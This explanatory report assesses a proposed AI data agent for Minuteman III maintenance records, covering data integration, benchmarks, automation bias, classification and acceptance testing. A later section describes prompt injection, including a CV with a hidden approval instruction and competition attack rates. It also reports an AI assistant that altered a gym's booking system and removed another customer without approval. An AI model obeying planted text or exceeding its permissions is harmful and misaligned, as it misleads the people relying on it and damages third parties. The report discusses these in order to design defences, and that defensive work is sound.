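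The Air Force could also avoid the lack of measurement that weakened the other programs. Before choosing a supplier, it could ask engineers to assemble the histories of, say, 30 guidance sets by hand, and record how long they took and how many errors a second engineer found. It could then repeat the exercise with the tool and compare the results.

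## How would an AI tool answer a question from about 60 data sources?

The Air Force has not published a design for the tool and may not have one, since it was asking companies what they could build. Developers generally build such tools by connecting the data sources, turning scanned pages into text, working out which records refer to the same part, and giving a language model a way to search the result.

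If a few power supplies from one lot, a batch of parts that a factory made together, had failed, an engineer might want to find the others before they fail too. The engineer might ask, "Which sites hold power supplies from lot 7, and when will spares run out?" This example, including its part names and numbers, is invented to show what each step involves.

### Connecting or copying the sources

Developers can leave records where they are and query each system when somebody asks a question, or they can copy everything into a central store at set times. A live query returns the latest entry, but it fails if the source is switched off, and frequent queries could slow an old system. A copy is faster to search but goes out of date.

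Many tools combine the two. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that the company's employees use to search about 70,000 datasets. Once a day, software prepares searchable descriptions of the tables, including their columns, how people have used them and experts' notes. The agent searches these descriptions to find the right table and can then query that table live.

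OpenAI has far more datasets than the Air Force has systems, but they are on one platform, whereas some of the Minuteman III data is on local hard drives. According to GovDash's summary, the tool should fit into "the existing technical environment", so the 60 systems would probably stay in use. Each type of system would then need a connector, a small program that reads its format. A language model can write much of that code, but someone must still grant it access to each system, and it can't explain a column that nobody has documented. Air's supply-chain software could be another source, though Breaking Defense reports that it is unclear how the two would interact.

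The lot 7 question needs three sources, and each has a different name for the power supply.

| Source | Name for the part | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| A missile wing's maintenance database | PWR SUP 28V | Serial number, site, and dates of installation and removal |
| Scanned delivery forms on a shared drive | Power supply assembly 7720-3 | Serial number and lot |
| The supply system | Stock item 50417 | Number on the shelf and number used each year |

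The maintenance database shows which sites have power supplies but not which lots they came from. The delivery forms record the lots, but they don't list the sites, and neither source has the stock figures.

### Reading the delivery form

A scanned form is a picture until software turns it into text. Older software does this with optical character recognition, which identifies one character at a time. Newer tools often use a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images and can use the layout of a page to match each number to its column.

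Suppose the form for lot 7 lists six power supplies, with serial numbers 4513 to 4518. The scan is faint, and the software reads the last number as 4S18. The maintenance database has no power supply with that number, so the answer would leave out the site that holds number 4518.

If all serial numbers for this part have four digits, the software can catch this mistake by flagging any that contain a letter for a person to check against the image. The same rule would miss 4518 misread as 4578, which also has four digits and might be the serial number of a real power supply from another lot. To catch that error, the software would need to compare the number with the other five on the form, which run in sequence.

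### Matching three names for one part

*Record matching* means deciding which entries in different systems refer to the same part, missile or site. Software usually starts by removing differences that don't matter, such as spacing, dashes and capitalization. It then looks for exact matches, scores the remaining pairs by similarity, and sends the doubtful ones to a person.

Similarity is little help in linking "7720-3" to "50417". The tool needs a third record, such as an engineering drawing whose parts list gives both numbers. "PWR SUP 28V" is ambiguous because it could also describe an older version of the power supply, 7720-2. A serial number alone isn't enough to identify a part, since a pump could also have the number 4518. The tool should match the part and serial numbers together.

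A missed match would leave a suspect power supply unnoticed in a silo, while a false match might send a team to a site that holds a good one. Missing a match is probably worse in this case, so engineers could set the software to accept weaker matches, then check them before sending anyone. They might choose a stricter setting for calculating failure rates, because false matches would mix up the histories of two parts.

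The tool can store each match as a link, such as "power supply 4518 *is installed at* site 88." Some developers keep these links in ordinary tables, and others use a graph database, which makes long chains of links easier to follow. Each link needs a reference to the record that supports it and a date, because parts move between sites. One wrong link can cause errors in many answers until an engineer corrects it.

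The tool also has to respect each user's permissions. OpenAI's agent lets employees query only the tables they can already open. The tool needs to filter out restricted records before the language model receives any data, because the model could otherwise reveal their contents in a summary. An engineer without access to one wing's database might therefore see three sites where a colleague sees four, so the answer should come with a warning that it may be incomplete.

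### From the question to a query

*Retrieval* means finding relevant records and giving them to a language model so that it can base its answer on them. Many tools convert each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A search for "power supply" can then find a document that uses only the abbreviation "PWR SUP". Embeddings are much less reliable for serial numbers, since 4517 and 4518 look almost the same but refer to different objects. The tool needs an exact search for serial numbers.

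Retrieval usually returns a fixed number of good matches, such as the best ten. That works well when an engineer wants the relevant page of a manual. It works badly for a question about *all* sites, because the eleventh match could be one of them. A language model should therefore use retrieval to find the right tables and then write a database query that returns every matching row. Most databases use a language called SQL for this. After the earlier steps have given the records common names, the query might be:

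```sql
SELECT installed.site, installed.serial_number
FROM installed
JOIN deliveries
  ON installed.part_number = deliveries.part_number
  AND installed.serial_number = deliveries.serial_number
WHERE deliveries.part_number = '7720-3'
  AND deliveries.lot = 7
  AND installed.removal_date IS NULL;
```

The query finds parts that appear in both the installation records and the delivery forms, then keeps those from lot 7. The last line excludes parts that maintainers have since removed. Suppose power supply 4515 was at site 60 until May 2026 and is now at the depot. If the model left out the last line, the query would still run without an error message, but its results would wrongly include site 60.

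The second half of the question is ambiguous. The supply system shows 60 spares, and the wings use 8 a year. At that rate, counting from January 2027, the spares would last seven and a half years, until the middle of 2034. But one of the 60 comes from lot 7, and an engineer who distrusts the lot would not want to use it. Replacing the four installed units would take four more. That leaves 55 spares, which would run out in late 2033. The tool should prompt the engineer to choose a calculation, then run it in ordinary code, which does the arithmetic the same way every time.

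### An answer with links to its records

A good answer would connect each statement to the records that support it.

| Statement in the answer | Records the engineer can open |
|---|---|
| Sites 12, 31, 47 and 88 hold power supplies from lot 7 | The delivery form and four installation records |
| The other two units are at the depot and on the shelf | A depot receipt and a stock entry |
| The serial number for site 88 was hard to read | An image of that line, with the name of the person who confirmed it |
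| Spares will last until late 2033 if the Air Force replaces lot 7 now | The stock count, the yearly use and the calculation |

OpenAI's agent works in a similar way. It summarizes its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the query results.

Links help a reader catch a site that doesn't belong in the list, because its record won't support the claim, but they help much less with omissions. If nobody had corrected 4S18, the answer would have listed three sites, each with an accurate link. The second row of the table guards against omissions because the form lists six units, so an answer that accounts for only five must have missed one.

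### How errors accumulate

The answer depends on at least five steps: reading the form, matching the part, finding the right tables, writing the query and calculating the date. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, and errors in one don't affect the others, the chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

About one answer in four or five would contain a mistake. If each of the five steps were right 98 percent of the time, all five would be right about 90 percent of the time.

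Checks between steps improve these figures if they find errors that somebody can then correct.

| Accuracy of each step | All five right, no checks | Checks fix half the errors | Checks fix 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 77 percent | 88 percent | 95 percent |
| 98 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent | 98 percent |

If each step is 95 percent accurate, checks that fix 80 percent of the errors at each step would help more than raising every step to 98 percent. Catching 80 percent of the wrong answers at the end would do about as well but would be harder, because errors are easier to find where they happen. The letter in 4S18 looks odd in a list of serial numbers, but an engineer reading the final answer would have no particular reason to notice that site 88 was missing.

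The checks also have to be independent. A model that rereads the same faint digit may make the same mistake, so comparing the form with an installation record would be a better test. Real errors aren't fully independent either. A bad scan can cause errors at several steps of the same answer, so the mistakes fall in fewer answers and the true figure is somewhat better than 77 percent.

Small error rates add up in long lists. Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Enginuity*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy parts tables from images of pages in US military manuals. Human checkers compared 50 of the tables with the originals and found that 819 of 830 items, or 98.7 percent, were right. Seven of the tables contained at least one error. At the same accuracy, a list of 40 serial numbers would be completely right only about 59 percent of the time.

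### How well do models read engineering drawings?

A drawing is harder to read than a table because much of its meaning is in lines and positions. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 large drawings. An answer was marked correct only if all its essential content was right. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 53 percent across mechanical, architectural and transportation drawings. It scored 59 percent on the mechanical ones, which are the most like drawings of missile parts.

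In a sample of the errors, only 12 percent came from misreading a detail, so clearer scans alone would not solve the problem. Almost half came from failing to work out how the objects in a drawing were related, such as which part connects to which.

Four models' average accuracy rose from 36 to 49 percent when they received four enlarged, overlapping sections in addition to the whole sheet. Letting them search for several relevant areas and reread those worked about as well. But a simpler version, which picked out likely areas and then reread them, reduced accuracy on mechanical drawings from 44 to 36 percent. Developers would have to test such methods on the Air Force's own drawings, which might be harder to read, since Li and colleagues left out drawings that people could not read reliably.

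Kumar and colleagues gave four models the simpler task of listing every numbered part in 494 parts diagrams from the military manuals. The models found between 61 and 87 percent of the numbers. Some lists stopped after 10 or 15 items when the diagram had more than 30, and some attached the right description to the wrong number. A program could catch many of the short lists by comparing them with the manual's parts table.

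Conventional character recognition found only 1 percent of the parts. This understates its ability, because the program searched for numbers with descriptions beside them, while the diagrams mostly had bare numbers, with the descriptions in separate tables. The scores for the models' descriptions also understate their accuracy, because the scoring penalized "self-locking nut" for not matching the manual's "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE", which means the same thing to an engineer.

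### How well do they query large databases?

Language models are already good with small, tidy databases. In *LuthorSQL* (2026), a Claude Opus model correctly answered 92 percent of 240 questions about eight newly built databases on subjects such as earthquakes and Formula 1 races, counting 13 faulty questions as misses. But many of the questions named the columns or codes needed, which an engineer in a hurry might not do.

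The closest test to the power-supply example is in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed six companies that were building data agents, then wrote 104 questions that reproduced the problems the companies described. Each question requires at least two databases, which often use different formats to identify the same thing. In some tables, the researchers also swapped characters that scanners confuse, such as 5 and S. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, was right 57 percent of the time. On a set of federal spending records with such swaps in the award numbers, it was right half the time.

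The agents usually found the right data. Only 11 percent of their wrong answers came from looking in the wrong place, while 57 percent came from carrying out a good plan badly and 31 percent from a bad plan. In one case, an agent searched for the word "MALE" and also counted every "FEMALE". Mistakes like this are easy to fix once somebody notices them, but the query gives no sign that anything is wrong.

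The researchers also withheld their hints about faults in the data, which changed accuracy by only a few percentage points on average. But with the spending records, the agents never discovered the swapped characters, searched less and returned wrong answers. The program office could avoid some of these errors by writing down the faults its staff already know about.

None of those questions required an agent to choose among 60 systems. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) tested that skill with 815 tasks and an average of 66 databases to choose from. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 5 chose exactly the right databases for about 480 tasks, also worked out how to combine them in 282, and completed the whole task in 94, or 12 percent of the total. Errors accumulated because each step was much less than 95 percent accurate.

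When a request was ambiguous, a single clarifying question raised the share of tasks for which models chose the right databases from 18–20 percent to 58–61 percent across four models. Even with clarification, the best result for the whole test was 17 percent. Some of the failures may reflect flaws in the test, because the wording of certain tasks left out conditions that the scoring required. The databases also covered unrelated subjects, such as films and songs. The Minuteman III systems all describe the same weapon, which should make it clearer how they fit together but harder to tell similar ones apart.

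An AI tool can also go wrong because it doesn't know an organization's private rules. In the power-supply example, staff might not count a unit as a spare until it has passed a test, and an outsider couldn't learn this from the column names. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, wrote 1,066 questions from real company data that mostly depend on such rules. The best system answered 7 percent correctly from the question and database structure alone, 16 percent when it also received long company documents, and 21 percent when experts picked out the relevant rules for it. Human experts given those same rules answered 84 percent of a sample correctly.

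A good benchmark score also does not guarantee that a system will work on a customer's database. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, had AI agents build eight small query-writing models for a real business customer. Only two met all the customer's requirements. One model answered 76 percent of a standard benchmark correctly, well above the target of 60 percent, but the customer's database rejected 13 of its 100 queries, over the limit of 10. In a separate test, agents had to find out what the customer wanted by asking questions, and they missed or misstated 40 percent of the requirements. The Air Force's engineers would need to check any list of requirements an AI system compiled.

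### What a hand-written dictionary adds

An AI tool can get much better results when people describe the data first. In *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026) gave a Gemini 3 Pro agent a semantic layer, which describes each column in plain words and specifies how the tables connect. The agent uses those descriptions to request information, and a conventional program translates each request into SQL. The agent can then build its final query from pieces that use the correct names.

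This system scored 94 percent on 547 difficult business questions. Earlier systems that worked directly with the databases scored 2 to 31 percent, but they also used older language models, so the dictionary may not explain all of the improvement.

The 94 percent score may be unreliable for two reasons. Kim and colleagues warn that people who write descriptions while looking at test questions can put the answers in the descriptions. The test may also be faulty. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited an edition of it, and Ma and colleagues report the resulting error rate as 62.8 percent. Unless someone corrected the answer key before Kim and colleagues used it, a score of 94 percent would mean that their system often agreed with wrong answers.

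The approach still makes sense for Minuteman III. The weapon will change slowly, so engineers could use a good dictionary of its data for many years. But the people who know the systems best would have to take time to write it, and the Air Force would have to update it whenever a system changed.

### How well do they answer from manuals?

The information for one repair may be spread across many pages. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) cites a job involving a connector in an Airbus A320's anti-skid braking system. The job required 62 sections of the maintenance manual and 11 supplements, which weighed more than six pounds when printed. The paper describes a retrieval tool for the manual of the Cessna 172, a small aircraft, that can find diagrams as well as text. Tools that search only text can miss a step or measurement that appears only in a picture.

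An AI tool can find the right page and still answer incorrectly. Kumar and colleagues gave four models 60 questions from an expert, along with the diagram and parts tables needed to answer them. The questions ranged from looking up a part number to working out which hardware a mechanic would need to replace during a repair. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant correct and complete, the models averaged between 2.6 and 3.2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but 60 questions are too few to rank the models reliably.

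The models often found the right area of the diagram but missed a quantity or misread a part's designation. Kumar and colleagues warn that a confident answer with the wrong part number could cause an ordering error or an incorrect installation, and they recommend against using such systems without human oversight. A tool could reduce the risk by taking part numbers from a checked table and using the language model only to find the right row.

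Stronger models have come out since many of these tests, so a tool built in 2027 would probably do better on all three tasks. The low scores also come from general-purpose systems working with unfamiliar material. A contractor with a few years, access to the engineers and only one weapon system to cover should be able to get higher scores. But the tests are too different from the missile's records to predict how much higher, so the Air Force would have to test the tool on questions of its own.

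### Which parts of the request need AI?

Much of what the Air Force asked for does not need AI. Companies have long combined databases and shown the results on dashboards, screens of charts and tables that update automatically.

| Part of the task | Conventional software | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data in near-real time | Works well once each system has a connector | Help with writing the connectors |
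| Combine records about one part | Follows fixed rules for known formats | Suggested matches that no rule covers |
| Search drawings and written reports | Finds exact words in clear text | Reading of diagrams, poor scans and unusual wording |
| Display the condition of the missiles | A dashboard is enough | Very little |
| Calculate when spares will run out | A formula is enough | Nothing, except help in choosing the formula |
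| Answer a question nobody planned for | A specialist has to write a query | A first version of the query within minutes |
| Control who sees which records | Fixed rules work well | Nothing |

A dashboard shows the same answer to everyone who asks the same question with the same permissions, and its developers can test each calculation once and reuse it. An agent may write a different query each time, so an engineer who asked the same question twice could get two different answers. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the best agent was right 57 percent of the time on a single try, and it answered 70 percent of the questions correctly at least once in five tries.

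The advantage of an agent is flexibility. Developers can't prepare a dashboard for every possible fault, and an engineer may not have time to wait for a database specialist. The most accurate agent in that test cost about 93 cents per try, much less than an hour of an engineer's time.

The Air Force could adopt two of OpenAI's practices. OpenAI's employees often repeated the same analyses, so the company lets them save the instructions as reusable workflows. It also continuously tests its AI agent during development on questions with known answers, to catch changes that make the agent worse. The Air Force could test the Minuteman III tool the same way, using any part histories that engineers compile by hand.

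AI can also do much of its work before anyone asks a question. A language model could read all the old delivery forms once, and people could check the doubtful entries. The lot 7 question would then need only a fixed query and a formula. A dashboard could run both for any lot number an engineer enters, and engineers would need the agent only for questions the dashboard does not cover.

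## What could go wrong with such a tool, and how could it be caught?

The tool could give an engineer a wrong answer that looks right, or combine records that are more sensitive together than separately. Text in a record could mislead the language model, an agent could do something nobody asked for, and the Air Force could lose its supplier. These problems all have partial remedies, but most of the remedies use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

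### Wrong answers that people accept

A wrong answer does harm only when somebody acts on it. In the power-supply example, if the tool listed three sites instead of four, an engineer would probably send teams to only those three. Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine's output *automation bias*. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

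Many of the experiments with experts come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

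Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included judging AI output. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT on six invented cases, and they scored 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning. The others scored 73 percent, because the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of their cases. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The second group still had unaltered advice on its other three cases, so the errors probably lowered scores on the affected cases by more than the 12-point gap between the groups.

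Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI help. The help improved their estimates overall, but they abandoned correct judgments for wrong advice at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

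*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the closest evidence about military users. It asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. When an algorithm gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

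Missile engineers might be less prone to automation bias than most of these groups. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias when experts did a task from their own job than when online workers judged something they knew little about. But the radiologists were also experts, reading mammograms, so expertise alone does not prevent it. A more accurate tool could even make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues note that earlier research found people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate.

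The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A link from each site to its installation record would therefore be more useful than a paragraph about how the tool reached its answer.

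Offering the engineer a choice of answers may not help much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two best answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. This helped when the model was right, but when it was wrong, people adopted an incorrect AI answer more often than not.

### Why a named engineer should approve decisions

The case for expert approval is that experts catch many mistakes, though not all. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5 percent of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the patient's data. Cardiologists who worked with the system usually noticed them, and their assessments had fewer errors overall.

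For Minuteman III, a named engineer could approve any decision that affects a missile or uses up scarce parts, such as removing a guidance set or accepting a substitute component. The engineer would sign for the decision itself, not just for having read the tool's answer. An engineer who may have to explain the decision two years later has a good reason to check the records behind it.

Human approval stops being a safeguard when engineers have too many answers to check. If one engineer had to check 20 answers a day at 15 minutes each, the work would take five hours, and the engineer would soon start approving answers without checking them. The program office could let staff use the tool freely for background reading and require a signature only for decisions with consequences.

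Engineers could also write down what they expect before they see the tool's answer, which reduces over-reliance, according to the research in *Trusting the Tool*. An engineer who remembered the size of the lot would notice if the answer left out a power supply. A newcomer wouldn't remember the lot, so this method works best for experienced engineers, who need the tool least.

### Unclassified records that become secret together

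Combining records can reveal a secret that no single record contains. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an "additional association or relationship" that meets the standard for classification and is not apparent from the separate items. This is called *classification by compilation*.

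An adversary might learn little from a single work order showing that one silo is off alert while a team replaces a pump. But a list of every silo off alert, with the date each will return, would show where the force was weakest and for how long. If the list also included failure rates and stocks of spare parts, the adversary could estimate when the Air Force would struggle to keep enough missiles ready.

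An engineer now needs hours to compile such a list, and somebody can review it before it circulates. The tool might produce one in a minute, in answer to an innocent question. Officials can't review every answer in advance, so they would have to decide which combinations of facts are sensitive and have developers turn those decisions into fixed rules. For example, a rule might stop the tool from showing the alert status of more than ten silos at once.

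A user could get around that rule by asking 45 questions about ten silos each, which would cover all 450. The tool could keep track of what each person had already seen, but it would have no record of what two colleagues had told each other. The rules would also block some legitimate work, because an engineer looking for a fault across all three wings needs this kind of list.

The Air Force could avoid much of this by running the tool on a secret network from the start. The Pentagon rates cloud services by *impact level*, which determines what information they may hold.

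| Impact level | What the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other information that needs little protection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Information classified up to secret |

If the first phase of the Minuteman tool ran in the cloud, it would need at least level 4, and probably level 5, because the records concern a nuclear weapon. If officials then decided that the collection as a whole was secret, the tool would have to move to level 6. The program office would save money by getting that decision before it buys anything.

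Starting at level 6 has a recent precedent. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication (NC3) Classified Maintenance Information System (CMIS)* (2025) asked companies about cloud software to manage maintenance information for equipment used to communicate with and control nuclear forces. The software had to meet level 6. The records differ from those in the Minuteman request, but the Air Force accepts that maintenance data can be classified.

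A secret system would have fewer users, and many engineers might go back to their spreadsheets. An impact level also doesn't solve the compilation problem within the system, because it covers how well the provider protects its servers, not whether a particular reader should see a particular answer.

### Records that mislead the language model

Records can also contain false text by accident, for example when they go out of date. A 2011 report might describe a part as safe to use, and a 2019 notice might withdraw that part from service. If the tool retrieved only the report, it would give a wrong answer with an accurate link to its source. Developers can reduce this risk by giving each document a date and a status, and by having the tool look for later documents about the same part. These steps won't help much if nobody recorded the withdrawal.

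Other text may be hostile. In a *prompt injection*, somebody puts words into a document that a language model later treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. He explains that a conventional database can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model processes both as one stream of text, so the risk may never disappear completely.

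Evidence from 2026 supports that warning. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead AI agents through the data they read, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. These rates come from deliberate attacks, so they don't indicate how often an ordinary document would mislead a model. But even at 0.5 percent, one attempt in 200 succeeds, which is not much protection against someone who can keep trying.

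A tool for missile records would be less exposed to planted instructions than one that reads email from strangers. Outsiders can't easily add a file to an Air Force network, though some of the documents come from suppliers and contractors. An insider could already falsify a record without AI, but that would mainly affect the part the record describes. A planted instruction might also affect the tool's answers about other parts.

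David C recommends relying on safeguards outside the model and limiting what it can do when it reads text from someone with few privileges. For example, a language model could read suppliers' delivery forms with no access to any database and produce only a part number, a serial number and a lot number. An ordinary program would reject any other output. This would block a hostile sentence copied from a form, but a false serial number in the correct format would still get through, so the program would also need to compare it with other records.

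### Agents that exceed their permissions

An agent can cause trouble without any attacker. In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had wanted a booking but had not approved those steps. A maintenance agent that could edit records might similarly make two conflicting stock figures match by changing the correct one.

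The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) advises organizations never to give an AI agent broad access, especially to sensitive data, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The US National Security Agency co-wrote it with other cybersecurity agencies from the United States and four allies. An agent that could freely search about 60 sources of nuclear missile data would be hard to reconcile with this advice. A search page with fixed queries and narrow permissions would fit it much better.

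The simplest protection is to give the tool *read-only access*, so that its account can view records but not change them. The database has to enforce this, because a model may not follow a written instruction not to edit. If the tool finds an error, it can send a note to the person responsible for that record. Each search should also run with the permissions of the engineer who asked, as they do at OpenAI, rather than through a master account that can open everything.

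Read-only access prevents damage to the records, but the tool could still show them to the wrong person or slow down an old database with too many queries. The Air Force would also need a log of each question, the searches that followed, the records the tool opened and the answer it gave. David C recommends watching for failed requests in particular, since an attacker often needs several attempts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends live monitoring and a way to stop an agent while it is working.

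Logs have weaknesses too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if an attacker takes over a trusted agent, the agent's actions can look legitimate in the log. Somebody has to read the entries, and the tool must not be able to alter them. A complete log would contain many of the tool's answers in one place, so it could be as sensitive as the records and would need the same protection.

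### Losing the supplier

The Air Force could also lose access to a language model that works well. In 2026, parts of the Pentagon lost access to Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic, because of a dispute over terms of use.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion. In January, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. He formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by 2 September.

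On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published that day, predicted that it probably would. No decision was known in early December, so the September ruling still stood.

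The ruling also covers contractors that build Claude into the department's systems, so a company could lose its place in the Minuteman project for using Claude in its product, even if it had no part in the dispute. Any supplier could also go out of business, raise its prices or withdraw an old model. If the missiles stay in service until 2050, the Air Force will probably have to replace the tool's language model many times anyway.

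To prepare for this, the Air Force could keep ownership of the data dictionary, the test questions and the confirmed matches between records, as it did with the database for its aircraft manuals. The contract could also require the supplier to show, before the Air Force accepts the tool, that it works with a second company's model. That would cost extra, and the second model might make different mistakes. Engineers would have to repeat the acceptance test after any change of model, even when the supplier calls the new one an improvement.

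### Would it be safer to leave the data scattered?

Scattered data is more secure in one way, because a spy or a faulty program that gets into one system doesn't automatically reach the other 59. But the engineers who need the data also have trouble reaching it. Their manual searches can produce plausible wrong answers too, usually without a log of where they looked.

In Air University's *Overcoming the Nuclear Enterprise Sustainment Crisis*, the missile wings report that many components no longer have a supplier, which has caused major backlogs. A replacement for the vehicle that lifts missiles into their silos failed when the wings first tried to use it. Air University's *Nuclear Sustainment*, from the wing at Minot, reports that units in the field were below their minimum level of essential equipment for more than two years.

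A search tool might have helped the program office see earlier how many sites needed the same part, or find an old drawing for a substitute. But it would not have made the missing parts, and the people dealing with a two-year shortage almost certainly knew about it already. The tool's benefit would therefore be real but limited, and would not justify taking every risk.

A read-only search tool with narrow permissions and links to its sources looks safer than leaving the data as it is. Its main danger is a wrong answer, which engineers already risk when they search by hand. An agent with broad access to all 60 sources is harder to justify, because it adds risks to save time on questions that fixed queries could often answer. The search tool would no longer look safer if tests showed that it made more serious mistakes than the engineers do.

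### Measuring the hours saved

An acceptance test should compare the tool with manual searches on the same tasks. The program office could draw 40 tasks at random from the previous year's work, so that the supplier can't choose easy ones. For each task, one engineer would search by hand and another would use the tool, because one person doing both would already know the answer the second time. The two engineers would swap methods for the next task.

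The time with the tool must include checking. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes an average of six hours by hand. With the tool it takes one hour of searching and an hour and a half of checking, which saves 3.5 hours. If the savings on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 3 hours, the 95 percent range for the average saving would be

3.5 ± 2.02 × 3 ÷ √40 ≈ 3.5 ± 1.0 hours

With 2,000 such tasks a year, the tool would save about 7,000 hours, with a range of 5,000 to 9,000. But if two full-time employees had to maintain the dictionary and review doubtful matches, their work would take 4,000 hours, reducing the net saving to about 3,000, with a range of 1,000 to 5,000. The "measurable amount" that the Air Force wants to negotiate could depend heavily on whether it counts those two jobs.

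### 300 questions with known answers

Experts should also test the tool's accuracy, not just its speed, by preparing questions and working out the answers by hand. They would first need to define a *serious error*. This could include one that might leave a suspect part in a silo, lead a team to install the wrong part or cause a mistaken order, but not a misspelled site name.

The test questions should be a random sample of what engineers actually ask, and the supplier must not see them in advance. Two experts should answer each question separately and settle any disagreement from the original records. If each expert needed four hours per question, 300 questions would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The Air Force would also learn how often its own experts make serious errors, which is the fairest standard for judging the tool.

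Suppose the tool answers all 300 without a serious error. The formula for an unbroken run of successful launches then gives an upper limit, p, on its true error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

With no serious errors in 300, the true rate is probably below about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent with one serious error and about 2.1 percent with two.

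A demand for no serious errors at all would also reject some good tools.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of no serious error in 300 questions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 74 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 22 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.2 percent |

A tool with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would fail the test more than three times out of four. The program office could use more questions, or allow one or two errors and accept a higher limit on the error rate. It should also count the questions the tool declines to answer, because a tool could pass easily by avoiding the difficult ones. Given how general-purpose agents have scored on difficult database questions, the first version of any tool would probably fail.

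A tool that passed the test could still make many mistakes. If engineers asked it 5,000 questions a year and 1 percent of the answers contained a serious error, there would be 50 serious errors a year. The test should therefore also measure how many errors engineers catch, by giving some of them answers with planted errors in a practice system. If they caught half, 25 serious errors a year could still affect maintenance.

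### Cases too rare for the test

A test in which the tool makes no errors gives almost no evidence about how it handles unusual questions. If a certain kind of question comes up once in a thousand, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 percent. The tool could get every such question wrong and still pass. These questions might involve a part whose number changed twice, or a site whose records moved from one wing's system to another.

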